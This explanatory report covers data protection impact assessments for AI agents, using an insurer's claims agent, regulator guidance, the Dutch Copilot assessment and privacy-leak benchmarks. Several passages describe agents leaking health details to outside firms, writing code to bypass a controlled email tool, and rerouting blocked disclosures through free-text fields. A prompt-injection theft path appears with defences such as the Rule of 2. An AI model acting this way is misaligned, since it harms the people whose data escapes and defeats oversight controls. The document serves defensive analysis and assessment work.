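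A customer still has to check what its supplier tells it. In its advertising report, the ICO found that organisations have become more dependent on suppliers for information about how data is processed. It wants them to obtain evidence about data sources, purposes, responsibilities and controls, rather than rely on labels or contractual promises. The finding applies just as well to the insurer, which knows what its model host does with claims emails only because the host has told it.

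The AEPD acknowledges that contracts for internet services often do not fit local law, and that providers change the terms, or even the service, without notice. It therefore asks controllers to check the terms throughout the life of the system, with automated tools if necessary, and suggests using an agent for this. The insurer has little bargaining power against a large model provider, so its options may be to withhold some data or find another supplier.

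### What should happen after launch?

The AEPD considers advance verification fragile and also warns that an agent's mistakes may be hard to reproduce. It suggests recording everything that went into a decision: the inputs, the data passed between intermediate steps, and the settings that control randomness in the model. Staff can then use these records to repeat the run. With the stairlift email, they could leave out the old claims notes and see whether the agent still contacted the firm. This works only if the insurer has also kept the search results and the same version of the model, which an outside host may have since replaced.

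The AEPD uses "traceability" to mean being able to follow a piece of data through its whole life. The controller should know where the data came from and when, who or what changed them, and where they went and for what purpose. The AEPD wants this to include the intermediate steps, especially if they involve special category data. A record of only the final outputs would include an appointment and a reply to the policyholder, but might omit the search query about a patient just home from hospital.

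Such a record itself contains personal data. The insurer's log would now also record the husband's stroke and show in detail how each employee works. The AEPD warns that logs of users' activity can become "hyper-surveillance". It recommends replacing names with codes, deleting records after a fixed period, and keeping the content of requests out of the logs of shared components such as the language model. The controller can store that content separately for each kind of processing, under its own rules. The ICO is asking for similar records. Rijo lists tamper-evident logs that identify which agent took each action, and audit trails that show whose data it used.

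Someone also has to review the records. The AEPD argues that a controller that automates its processing must automate supervision at least as much, using clear criteria for correct and incorrect behaviour. The ICO says organisations may need a separate system to read the logs and intervene, but that it is unclear whether they can effectively monitor a growing number of agents. Organisations may have to rely on other agents for supervision, and those agents would presumably need checking too.

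The AEPD also recommends that a human approve certain actions beforehand. It counts sending a message as irreversible, along with making a payment or permanently deleting data. This would change the insurer's arrangement, in which a person watches while the agent acts. The reviewer needs enough authority to overrule the agent, enough knowledge to judge its decision, and enough time for each case. If the insurer handles 40,000 claims a year and a proper check takes two minutes, checking one email per claim would take about 1,330 hours a year, or most of a full-time job. If only one claim in 20 involved an email to an unfamiliar address, checking just those emails would take about 67 hours and would have caught the stairlift email.

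The AEPD tells controllers to assume that some failures will happen and wants them to prepare a response that limits the harm. The insurer could decide in advance who will contact a firm that received medical information by mistake, ask it to delete the email, and tell the person it concerns.

### What about people who do not know that an agent is involved?

The husband had no reason to think that software would read about his stay in hospital. The Data Protection Commission raised this problem in its December statement. It said that if somebody connects an agent to their email or private messages, the people who write to them are unlikely to know that the agent exists or may process their data. It described the agent's access to private information as "on an unprecedented scale".

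The companies' commitments in that statement are narrower. Several of them had planned to train AI models on data that an agent or similar tool extracted from private messages, and they have now agreed not to. The Commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR. It also told the companies not to train on special category data unless they fully comply with the law. These limits on training do not prevent an agent from reading a message, combining it with other records or sending part of it to a third party during a task. The Commission said it would continue to assess other issues with agents, together with other European authorities, but did not mention DPIAs.

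The insurer's mailbox also differs from a private inbox because people who write to a claims department expect the company to read and use what they send. The policyholder may have expected this, but it is less clear that her husband did. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when an organisation uses people's information without their knowledge. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that obtains someone's data from another source generally has to inform that person within a reasonable period, and no later than the first disclosure if it plans to pass the data to another recipient. The agent emailed the stairlift firm within minutes, and nobody had told the husband anything.

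### Where do the authorities disagree, and what have they left open?

All three authorities apply existing law to agents. In its advertising report, the ICO concluded that agents and language models do not create a new set of data protection requirements, though they can change how organisations need to apply existing ones. In March 2026, the ICO published a paper with the British regulators for competition, finance and communications. According to Rijo, all four agreed that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection cover agents.

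The ICO and the AEPD disagree mainly about control. The ICO expects that fully specifying what an agent should do will become harder as agents grow more capable, and it concentrates on the decision to deploy them and on limiting their access. The AEPD blames unpredictable behaviour on poor control. If the insurer could not say what kinds of firm its agent would write to, the AEPD would probably see a design fault to correct before launch. Under the ICO's approach, the insurer might be able to go ahead if it had limited the agent's access and could justify the remaining risk. An insurer in the EU would be safer following the AEPD.

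The AEPD suggests, among other things, fixing the main steps of a task by hand and letting the model work out the details within each step. Its example is a law firm that sets the stages of a court case and leaves the agent to reason about each one. The insurer could do this without going back to the old program by fixing three stages: checking the policy, booking a repair from its approved firms, and replying to the customer. The agent could still interpret a confusing email or find a suitable time before Thursday. It would pass the stairlift issue to a member of staff, because none of the three stages allows it to contact a new company.

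Other authorities offer less to compare. The EDPB's draft form is for DPIAs in general. The AEPD refers readers to Singapore for governance frameworks. The Infocomm Media Development Authority there has published a model framework for agentic AI, but the authority regulates media and telecommunications as well as data protection, and its framework has no force under the GDPR.

The ICO admits that policy alone cannot solve many of the problems with agents, and in its call for evidence it asks whether legal uncertainty has delayed or stopped deployments. Some of that uncertainty comes from the authorities themselves. The AEPD tells controllers to document their data flows, and the ICO tells them to define their purposes clearly, but neither explains how precisely a DPIA must describe a recipient that the agent has yet to find. They also do not say whether one unlisted disclosure would breach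 Article 35, or only the rules on minimisation and lawful use. The insurer could describe approved repair firms as a category and prohibit all other recipients, which the Spanish and British documents do not appear to rule out.

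## Can an assessment approve a range of data flows instead of a list?

If the insurer approves one category of repair firm and prohibits every other recipient, it has approved a permitted range. This is a set of sources, data categories, purposes and recipients, and the agent may choose freely within it. Some product safety laws already let regulators approve a manufacturer's planned changes in advance, which is a similar idea. The GDPR doesn't mention permitted ranges, so the case for them has to rest on the general wording of Article 35. The strongest version has four premises:

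1. Article 35 requires the insurer to assess types of operation, not individual events.
2. An agent can move data only through its tools, so fixed tools and permissions limit what can flow.
3. If the insurer can justify the most harmful flow within those limits, it can justify the milder ones too.
4. Software outside the model enforces the limits, whatever the model decides.

If all of this is true, the insurer can assess every possible flow before launch without predicting which ones will happen.

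### Does the law allow approval by type?

The premise about types is the easiest to defend, because Article 35 lets one DPIA cover similar operations with similar high risks.

Public bodies already use this freedom for AI systems. Økonomistyrelsen, a Danish government agency for public finances, has assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, for authorities across the Danish state. Its *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) covers three uses: general internal work, an internal support chat, and help with cases about citizens, such as drafting a decision. It excludes automated decisions, profiling, any chat with citizens, and whole areas of work such as criminal and asylum cases.

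This approval is incomplete because each authority has to supplement the DPIA on nine points, including the personal data it will process, its legal basis and its limits on access. The agency rated the remaining risk as low to medium and concluded that it did not have to consult the Danish regulator. The document therefore shows what one careful public body considers lawful, but no regulator approved it through such a consultation.

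Because the risks must be similar, the insurer also has to divide its range of data flows into fairly small parts, and an ordinary booking and the stairlift email could not be in the same part.

### From two million sequences to nine pairings

The insurer's agent has six tools. With one call it has 6 options, with two calls 6², and so on. The number of possible sequences of one to eight calls is

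6 + 6² + 6³ + … + 6⁸ = 2,015,538.

Nobody can review two million sequences, but most of the differences between them don't affect what leaves the company. An agent that checks the calendar twice before writing to a customer discloses no more than one that checks it once. Disclosure depends on which internal records the agent could have read and which outward channel it used. The insurer has three internal sources (the mailbox, the customer database and the calendar) and three outward channels (web search, email and the booking service), so there are nine pairings.

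These nine pairings cover all two million sequences because the assessor assumes that the agent may already have read anything it is able to read by the time it sends something. The insurer could decide the nine cells like this.

| Internal source | Web search | Email | Booking service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Approve a type of repair and a town, both chosen from menus. Refuse any wording from the customer's email. | Approve a reply about the claim to the policyholder. Refuse other recipients. | Approve a damage code and preferred times. Refuse free text. |
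| Customer database | Refuse. | Approve details of cover and the policyholder's own contact details. Refuse notes on past claims. | Approve the name, address and telephone number. Refuse everything else. |
| Calendar | Refuse. | Approve the time of the visit. Refuse other customers' visits. | Approve free time slots. Refuse the names of staff and other customers. |

The insurer can approve a search for "stairlift repair" in a large town because those words don't identify a household. Nothing in the customer database would improve the search, so the insurer prohibits sending any data from the database to the search. Replies go to the address on the policy, not the address the email came from, because an impostor could write in about somebody else's claim.

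Under these rules, the agent could still find the stairlift firm but could not write to it. It would instead pass the firm's name to a member of staff.

If the agent also read from long-term memory, that fourth source would bring the table to twelve pairings. A single message can also draw on several sources at once. Three sources can combine in seven ways, so a table with a row for each combination would have 21 cells, which is still manageable. The insurer can assess the constant flow to the model's host separately.

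### How one open field undoes the saving

The table is short because each claim has one permitted email recipient and the search tool accepts only items from menus. With 30 types of repair and 200 towns, the agent can produce 6,000 queries, and a computer could print them all for someone to check.

Suppose the insurer replaces the menus with a free-text box. A query of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10⁴⁰ forms. Most are nonsense, but the insurer can no longer list and check the rest. A filter for medical terms would catch "stroke" but miss "can't manage the stairs since he came home".

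An open address field causes a similar problem. If the agent can write to anyone, the table still has nine cells, but the three in the email column no longer describe flows that an assessor can judge. The recipient might be a stairlift firm, a neighbour, the husband's employer or a fraudster, and software often can't identify which from the email address alone. The insurer could add a column for each kind of recipient, but it would have to think of every kind in advance and rely on the agent to sort addresses correctly.

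An open field also makes the worst case more serious. The worst email permitted under a closed list discloses too much to a policyholder about her own claim, whereas an open field permits an email that discloses a family's medical history to someone who wants to harm them. The insurer would have to justify that possibility, show convincingly that it is very unlikely, or consult the supervisory authority.

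### Is it enough to judge the worst flow?

If the insurer can justify giving the booking company a customer's name, address and telephone number with a damage code, it doesn't need a separate risk assessment for a booking without the telephone number, because that booking discloses less. This saves a lot of work, but a DPIA has to consider more than harm.

Necessity is another. A repairer can clear a blocked gutter while nobody is at home, and so may not need the telephone number. If so, sending it would breach data minimisation, even though it would do less harm than many flows the insurer has approved. A defender of permitted ranges can accept this, because a DPIA does not make every later disclosure lawful. The insurer still has to obey the minimisation rule on each booking, and it can build part of that rule into the range by having the booking tool include the number only for indoor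 repairs.

A more worrying objection is that the assessor may not recognise the worst flow. If a policyholder has separated from her husband and both are still on the policy, the database may contain his new address, and an email to her about her own claim could put him in danger by mentioning it. The assessor might miss this because the source, the recipient and the purpose would all seem to be in order. The table therefore allows the agent to send only the policyholder's own contact details. With nine cells and a few fields in each, a team has a fair chance of spotting such cases, though it may still miss some.

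Flows that are harmless individually can also reveal sensitive information together. A booking company that repairs a grab rail, then a ramp and then a stairlift at one address can work out that a disabled person probably lives there. The insurer would not find this risk by judging only the worst single booking, so it should also ask what each recipient could learn from several years of permitted bookings.

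### Keeping the agent within the range

The range is only useful if the agent cannot leave it. Kaptein and colleagues argue that an instruction in the prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot prevent it. They consider access control real enforcement, since an agent without an email tool cannot send email.

The simplest form of access control is a tool allowlist, which names the tools an agent may use and blocks all others. It is easy to check, but if it includes an email tool, it allows harmful emails as well as useful ones.

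The insurer can therefore also restrict the arguments, the details the model fills in when it calls a tool. The AEPD lists rigid formats for these details among its safeguards. For example, the booking tool could accept only a damage code and a time slot. Its software would add the name and address from the policy, so the model would never supply them.

A closed recipient list works the same way for addresses. It can be an actual list, such as the insurer's 300 repairers, or a rule, such as "the address on this policy". A rule is often better because the address it permits changes with each claim. A list of all 40,000 claimants would let the agent send one customer's details to another.

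Per-task access rights limit what the agent can read. When a claim arrives, ordinary software opens a task for that policy number, and the database tool returns data only about that policy until the task ends. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber recommends giving agents data only for the short time they need it and then revoking access. She also recommends that, before deployment, organisations assess every field an agent can read. Her example is a procurement agent, which may not need entire litigation files if a supplier's risk score is enough.

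With these limits in place, the model requests a visit for a certain policy, with a damage code and a time. The software confirms that booking is an approved tool, that the policy belongs to the current task, and that the code and time are valid. It adds the contact details and sends the request only after these checks pass. If one fails, nothing leaves the company, and the model receives an error message.

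The error message may create a new problem. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents toward paths that nobody anticipated. If the insurer blocked the email to the stairlift firm but left a free-text note on the booking form, the agent might use the note to tell the ceiling repairer that the resident had a stroke and the lift is broken, in case the repairer could help. The insurer would then have moved the disclosure from the stairlift firm to the repairer. It therefore has to test the limits together, not one tool at a time.

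### The "Rule of 2"

The AEPD includes a "Rule of 2" in its chapter on risk management. The technology company Meta published a rule of almost the same name in October 2025. Under Meta's version, an agent should meet no more than two of three conditions in a single session:

- it processes input that the organisation cannot trust
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

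An attacker who plants instructions in an email can steal data only if the agent reads the email, has access to data worth stealing, and can send it out. If a task requires all three, a human should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions, or the organisation should find another reliable way to check them.

The insurer's agent meets all three conditions, because strangers can write to the mailbox, the database is private, and three of the tools communicate externally. One solution is to split the work between two models. The first reads the customer's email and fills in a form with only fixed options. The second, which never sees the email, uses the form to look up the policy and book the repair. An attacker could still make the first model choose the wrong damage code, but would find it hard to pass a hidden instruction through a menu of 20 codes.

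The rule guards against attacks, but nobody attacked the insurer in the stairlift case. An agent that worked only from notes typed by trusted staff would satisfy the rule and could still disclose someone's stroke to a repair firm, so the insurer also needs the nine decisions.

### Where the limits fail

The agent can reveal something it has inferred without sending any prohibited data. Suppose the booking form has an access menu with the option "resident cannot come to the door". The agent reads about the husband's stroke and selects that option. The medical note stays in the company, but the repairer learns something about the man's health. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D divide an agent's authority into rights to access data, draw inferences, use tools and take actions. The insurer can control access and tools with ordinary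 software. It can also prohibit inferences about health in its DPIA, but it has no simple way to stop a model from drawing them. Information-flow control, which restricts where labelled data may go, may help if the label carries over to the agent's conclusions. The safest response is probably to remove the menu option and have staff arrange those visits.

Free text is difficult to avoid completely. A customer who has written three paragraphs about a flooded kitchen will expect a proper answer, and limiting the agent to templates would make its replies worse. A fixed recipient reduces the danger, since the text goes to someone who already knows most of it, but the example of the separated couple shows that some danger remains.

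The tool list is a much weaker limit if the agent can write and run its own code. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a small function to send emails directly, bypassing the email tool that its organisation controls. They add that most agents in companies cannot yet run code without restrictions. An organisation that wants its agent to run code can use a closed environment with no network connection of its own, so the agent still needs an approved tool to send anything out.

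NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) takes a stricter approach. It covers agents that staff in English health organisations build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and related tools. For one of these tools, NHS England allows only agents built from settings, without custom code. It also blocks connectors to external programming interfaces, which would let agent builders combine health service data with any outside service they chose.

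Some agents find new tools while they work. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, an agent requests a list of available tools from a server, and the server's owner can add one at any time. NHS England rated untested MCP servers as a medium risk before safeguards. An insurer that used such a server could stay within its approved range of data flows by fixing the list of tools on the day of approval and rejecting later additions until someone had assessed them.

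Other agents are harder to keep out, because a recipient the insurer has already approved may start using one. If the booking company replaced its form with an agent, that agent might ask whether anyone in the house has trouble with stairs, and the insurer's agent might answer. Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar problem in a bank, where one agent advises on deals and another trades. Confidential information can cross the barrier between the two departments even though each agent stays within its permissions. In both cases, assessing one agent's tools would not be enough. The insurer could insist on the old form or limit what its agent may answer.

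### How Dutch assessors dealt with Copilot

A Dutch DPIA of Microsoft 365 Copilot applied this approach to a real product. SLM Rijk, the government's team for managing its largest software suppliers, commissioned it. It appeared in December 2024 together with one for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions. Microsoft's de Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*, calls it an overarching DPIA that helps the two organisations buy technology.

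When an employee types a request, Copilot searches for emails, documents and chats that might help to answer it. Nobody could list those searches in advance, so the assessors described the route the data takes. According to a summary by IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, Copilot searches through an interface called Microsoft Graph. Graph provides access to core applications such as SharePoint, Outlook and Teams, as well as security services, Windows and the business software Dynamics. It also uses metadata about how people behave. In a draft DPIA for its own use of Copilot, the ICO (2024) also treats Graph as a bridge and asks what effect switching it on would have.

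The Dutch assessors found four high risks. In September 2025, SURF published the consultancy Privacy Company's revision for education. That revision, *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), reports two medium and nine low risks.

| High risk in December 2024 | Main reason | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot properly see the data held about them | Microsoft's answers to requests were incomplete and hard to understand | Low |
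| Copilot produces incorrect or incomplete personal data | Users may not notice the errors, and the chat format encourages too much trust | Medium |
| Microsoft is not open about the data it collects on users | It had not documented the exact types of data | Low |
| Someone could re-identify people from coded usage data | Microsoft could keep the data for more than ten years in some cases | Medium |

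Three of the four risks concern data that Microsoft collects about the people who use Copilot. These flows do not depend on a model's choices, and the assessors could measure them. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes how Privacy Company intercepted network traffic and found 208 types of usage event. None of the four was the risk that Copilot might retrieve an unexpected document. In this case, the supplier's poor documentation was a bigger obstacle than Copilot's unpredictable searches.

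IBD warns, however, that organisations often fail to restrict access to their SharePoint documents, so Copilot's searches can use documents the employee should not see. Microsoft sells tools for labelling sensitive files, but most municipalities had not used them because of the work involved. Permissions do limit what can flow, but they may allow much more than the organisation believes. The insurer would have to check the actual permissions before copying the official ones into its DPIA.

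Much of the improvement came from Microsoft. It expanded its documentation, explained gaps in its answers to users and said it would keep usage data for 18 months, which Privacy Company still considers excessive. It also promised to change the interface to encourage users to check Copilot's answers, but had not yet done so. The changes are needed because in one test Copilot suggested five scientific papers with different titles that all led to the same document.

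Customers also had to narrow the range of data flows. One condition in SLM Rijk's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (December 2024) was that organisations should not adopt uses aimed at processing personal data. IBD advised municipalities never to use Copilot with health or criminal data, and listed the DPIA's recommendation to withhold licences from accounts with access to sensitive data such as personnel files. The 2025 revision allows limited use, but Privacy Company stresses that many of the low ratings hold only if institutions take the recommended measures, such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing.

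Microsoft's Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, reports that a reassessment in May left the advice and both medium risks in place. As the product's supplier, Microsoft naturally emphasises that organisations may use it. The University of Twente is proceeding cautiously, with a pilot for 250 staff that Kuipers (2026) describes in *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*.

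The Dutch case supports permitted ranges for retrieving data, but it is less informative about sending data. Copilot shows its answer to the employee who asked, and that person decides what to do with it. With Bing blocked, the outside recipients are Microsoft and its subcontractors. By contrast, the insurer's original agent chose its own recipients, and no employee read the email before it went to the stairlift firm.

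### How wide should the range be?

A wide range makes it hard to write a meaningful DPIA. NHS England's assessment covers agents that its member organisations have yet to design, so it says that the data will vary with the use. It gives purposes such as improving "user efficiency". It says that whether all the data items are necessary depends on the needs of local organisations and users. These statements are honest, but nobody could use them to judge whether a particular agent needs a particular record. NHS England therefore makes each organisation responsible for further DPIAs where necessary.

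Approving a wide range of data flows can also hide errors. NHS England states that no personal data will go to other organisations, but in the same document it describes Microsoft as an independent controller for Bing searches, which may involve processing in the United States. It also rates the remaining risk from older, less protected environments as low, but says the risk is live and nobody can mitigate it until adequate controls are in place.

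Approving only a narrow range of data flows can reduce one risk but increase another. IBD warns that without Bing, Copilot relies on older information and gives less accurate answers. Blocking Bing may therefore increase the risk of inaccurate personal data, one of the two risks that the Dutch assessors still rate as medium.

For the insurer, the main drawback of a narrow range is the staff time it takes. If one claim in 20 needs contact with a firm outside the approved list, staff must handle 2,000 claims a year. At ten minutes each, this takes about 333 hours. The policyholder with the broken stairlift might also wait until Monday for an answer that the agent could have given in minutes. The insurer should count this delay among the harms of a narrow range when it weighs them against the benefits.

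The insurer can widen the approved range in stages. It could start with the nine decisions in the table and record why the agent passes cases to staff. If 300 of the 2,000 cases involve stairlifts, it could assess stairlift firms as a new category, sign contracts with a few of them, and let the agent send them an address and the make of the lift.

NHS England similarly allows exceptions. It judged that agents acting without a person prompting them were "more likely than not" to cause harm and that the harm would be serious. It blocked the connector that makes such agents possible and lowered the risk rating from high to low. An organisation that wants such an agent has to apply for an exception.

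## Can testing before launch predict where an agent will send data?

Even if the agent keeps to the insurer's table of nine decisions, it writes its own replies to policyholders, and these can disclose more than they should. The EDPB's form includes a question about how likely that is. The earlier figure of one unnecessary health disclosure in 2,000 claims was only an assumption, and the insurer needs evidence for its answer. It could run the agent on sample claims with a dummy email tool that records messages instead of sending them. It could then count the stray flows, meaning disclosures outside the permitted range. Such a test quickly reveals a frequent mistake, but showing that a mistake is rare is much harder.

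### How often do agents share or collect too much?

Researchers have built several benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, to measure this with invented personal data. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave agents tasks such as commenting on a software change, along with a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier step, when the agent collects data. In one example, the agent needs two laboratory results but can request the patient's whole record. The insurer's agent had a similar choice when it opened the old claims notes to find the make of a stairlift.

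Other benchmarks focus on who receives the data. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) used everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies list while a personal shopping list is also open. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents work across email, documents, calendars and other applications. One agent included an applicant's old criminal record in a hiring update for a manager. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) arranged tasks in sequences, with new emails and calendar entries arriving in between. They note that PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, supplied all the context in advance and judged only one final action.

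| Benchmark | Tasks | Agents | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDAM, by Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 246 tasks on copies of shopping, coding and discussion websites | Six, using GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 models | Irrelevant sensitive data appear in something the agent types | 10–46% of tasks |
| PrivacyPeek, by Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 cases in 16 fields, such as healthcare and finance | Ten, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The agent obtains sensitive data beyond the minimum for the task | 7–52% of cases |
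| AgentCIBench, by Goel and Gurevych | 117 personal assistant scenarios | 15, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | The final output contains an item from a forbidden list | 14–98% of scenarios |
| AgentCIScope, by Guo and colleagues | 936 tasks across 11 applications | 12, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | A protected item reaches a prohibited destination | 33–94% of tasks |
| PrivacyBench, by Staab and colleagues | 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences | Six, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | A sensitive fact reaches someone who may not know it | 11–32% of tasks, 47–87% of sequences |

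How often an agent leaks data depends heavily on the model it uses. In Guo and colleagues' tests, agents using Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra leaked on 32.5% to 45.0% of tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked on 94.4%. Every agent completed more than 93% of its tasks, so the insurer could not identify one that leaks data by checking whether repairs get booked. Staab and colleagues likewise found that 86% to 92% of leaks happened on tasks where the agent did what the user wanted.

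Leak rates also vary with the type of data and the type of output. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time and booking details 76.5% of the time, but credit card information only 17.1% of the time. They also leaked health data less often than general personal information. In AgentDAM, at least one model leaked on 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a discussion post, but on only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. This supports the insurer's decision to use menus instead of free text where it can.

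None of these percentages belongs in the insurer's likelihood box. Guo and colleagues reworded instructions to make agents more likely to share too much, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked data. Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios that cause leaks, and they warn against reading their rates as estimates of risk in real use. The benchmarks may also miss some leaks. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, concludes that every benchmark it covers tests only one place where data can escape, such as a database or the agent's memory. The insurer can use these results to compare models and decide what to test, but it needs its own tests to estimate how often its agent will leak data.

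### Do privacy instructions help?

In two studies, instructions reduced leakage but had mixed effects on task completion. Zharmagambetov and colleagues told their agents what counts as sensitive and gave them worked examples. Leakage fell from 10–46% to 6–18%, but the agents completed slightly fewer tasks. Goel and Gurevych tried three sets of instructions, one of which made the agent, before writing, name the recipient and say what would be appropriate to share. Average leakage, excluding scenarios the agents refused, fell from 51.7% to 15.8–19.0%, and the agents completed more tasks.

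Staab and colleagues had much less success with an instruction to preserve the user's privacy, which changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points in the three models they tried. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that share fell from 89.5% to 86.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that instructions prevented only a small part of the unnecessary collection. *GapLeak* (2026) studied websites manipulated to draw out personal data and found that instructions reduced disclosure only partly and made agents less successful at their tasks.

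Detailed instructions may work better than general ones, but the experiments also differed in their models and tasks, so their results cannot confirm this. The insurer should run its own test claims with and without its instruction. Until then, it has little basis for lowering the risk score because of that instruction.

### Does the same agent do the same thing twice?

Guo and colleagues ran every task five times. Claude Opus 5, working in the Claude Code software, leaked on 32.5% of tasks in the first run and on 46.0% in at least one of the five runs. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share rose from 49.4% to 68.7%. Across all 12 agents, the increase ranged from 4 to 19 percentage points, so testing each task once misses some leaks.

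If Opus 5 had a 32.5% chance of leaking on every task, independently on each run, it would leak at least once in five runs on 86% of tasks (1 − 0.675⁵). The actual figure is 46.0%, which suggests that many tasks nearly always or nearly never cause a leak, while a smaller group cause one on some runs but not others.

Experiments on task completion also found that agents' results vary more on some tasks than on others. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent's overall score barely changed over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios had mixed results. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. *ContractBench* (2026) reports more consistent behaviour, with 86.6% of the combinations of model and task giving the same result in all three runs. Its tests used a simulated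 clock and set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports that results can vary even at that setting because of how the provider groups and distributes requests.

The insurer therefore has to decide how to count a test claim that leaks in one run out of five. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several users, counts an item as leaked if it leaks in any run, because a single leak proves that the item can get out. This is the right way to find where the agent needs a safeguard. To estimate the number of leaks in a year, the insurer should use the average across runs, since the agent will normally handle each real claim once.

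It also has to decide whether to measure leaks per message or per claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash handled 89.5% of the tasks in PrivacyBench without a leak. The average sequence had roughly six tasks, so at that rate about 0.895⁶ = 51% of sequences would have no leak. The actual figure was 52.9%. A leak rate that looks tolerable for each email may be much less tolerable for a policyholder who exchanges six emails with the agent.

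### What do 1,000 clean tests prove?

Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 test claims and finds no stray flow. If the agent's true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

If the true problem rate were above 0.3%, the chance of getting 1,000 clean runs would be less than 5%, so 0.3% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

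At 40,000 claims a year, a 0.3% rate would mean 120 stray flows a year. A larger company whose agent handles 50,000 tasks a month could have up to 150 a month. The real numbers may be far lower, but the tests cannot rule these figures out. If the insurer had found one stray flow in its 1,000 runs, the upper limit would be about 0.47%.

It takes about 6,000 clean runs to support the conclusion that the rate is below one in 2,000. For one in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 runs, more than seven years' worth of the insurer's claims.

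The tests can also miss a problem that is almost certain to appear later. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a failure with rate *ε* is absent from *m* tests but occurs at least once in *N* real tasks:

(1 − *ε*)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − *ε*)ᴺ].

If one in 2,000 claims causes a stray flow, the insurer has about a 61% chance of seeing none in 1,000 tests, and would then expect about 20 among the 40,000 real claims in the first year. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) likewise notes that tests of language models in general can miss failures simply because there are far more real queries than test queries.

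### When does the 0.3% limit not hold?

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the test claims have the same mix as real ones, and that the agent stays the same, but none of these assumptions is quite true in practice.

Writing 1,000 different test claims is laborious, so the insurer might write 50 and run each one 20 times. But repeats of the same claim tend to give the same result. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, 78% of the variation in an agent's scores was between tasks and 22% was between repeats of the same task. If stray flows clustered as strongly, the 1,000 runs would contain about as much information as 63 independent ones (1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.78)), and the upper limit would be nearly 5%. Real claims are not independent either, so stray flows may come in bursts. A storm can bring in hundreds of similar emails in a week, and an agent with memory may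 repeat an earlier mistake.

The mix of claims matters because some are much riskier than others. Suppose 2% of claims mention somebody's health. A representative set of 1,000 tests would include about 20 of these, and 20 clean runs only show that the rate of stray flows among such claims is below 14%. At a rate just under that, health-related claims alone could produce about 110 stray flows a year. If the insurer began to cover stairlifts and health-related claims rose to 6% of the total, they could produce more than 330.

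The insurer can include a higher proportion of health-related claims in its tests than it receives in practice, then adjust the result to match the real mix. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this, but the tester has to know how the test mix differs from the real one. The insurer knows last year's mix but not next year's. It also cannot treat attackers' emails as part of a random sample, because attackers choose them to make the agent fail.

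The agent changes whenever the model's host updates the model or the insurer edits a prompt or a tool. The software around the model also affects how often it leaks data. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code but on 43.6% in another framework, OpenClaw. The insurer should therefore record the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools and surrounding software it tested.

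The way the insurer runs its tests can also make the calculation invalid. If it finds a leak, rewrites the prompt and repeats the same 1,000 claims, a clean result may only mean that the new prompt suits those claims, so the insurer needs to test it on new ones. The insurer also cannot check results as it goes and stop once they look good enough, because the simple formula assumes that the number of tests was fixed in advance. Li and colleagues developed a method that stays valid no matter when the tester stops.

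A test also needs a person or program to recognise leaks. Guo and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with a human on 92% of 50 tasks. Li and colleagues warn that a judge that misses failures makes the agent look safer than it is. They propose that people check a random sample of the judge's decisions and use the results to correct the estimate of the agent's safety. In one experiment, this reduced the number of human checks from about 3,000 to 900, but required nearly three times as many test runs.

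### Why are rare, severe disclosures harder to score?

The example of the separated couple shows why a random sample is a poor guide to severe harm. Suppose four claims a year, or one in 10,000, come from a household where disclosing a new address could put someone in danger. A random set of 1,000 claims would include no such household about 90% of the time. The insurer could get a perfect result without testing the disclosure it fears most, and would then have no evidence for a score of "very unlikely" in the DPIA.

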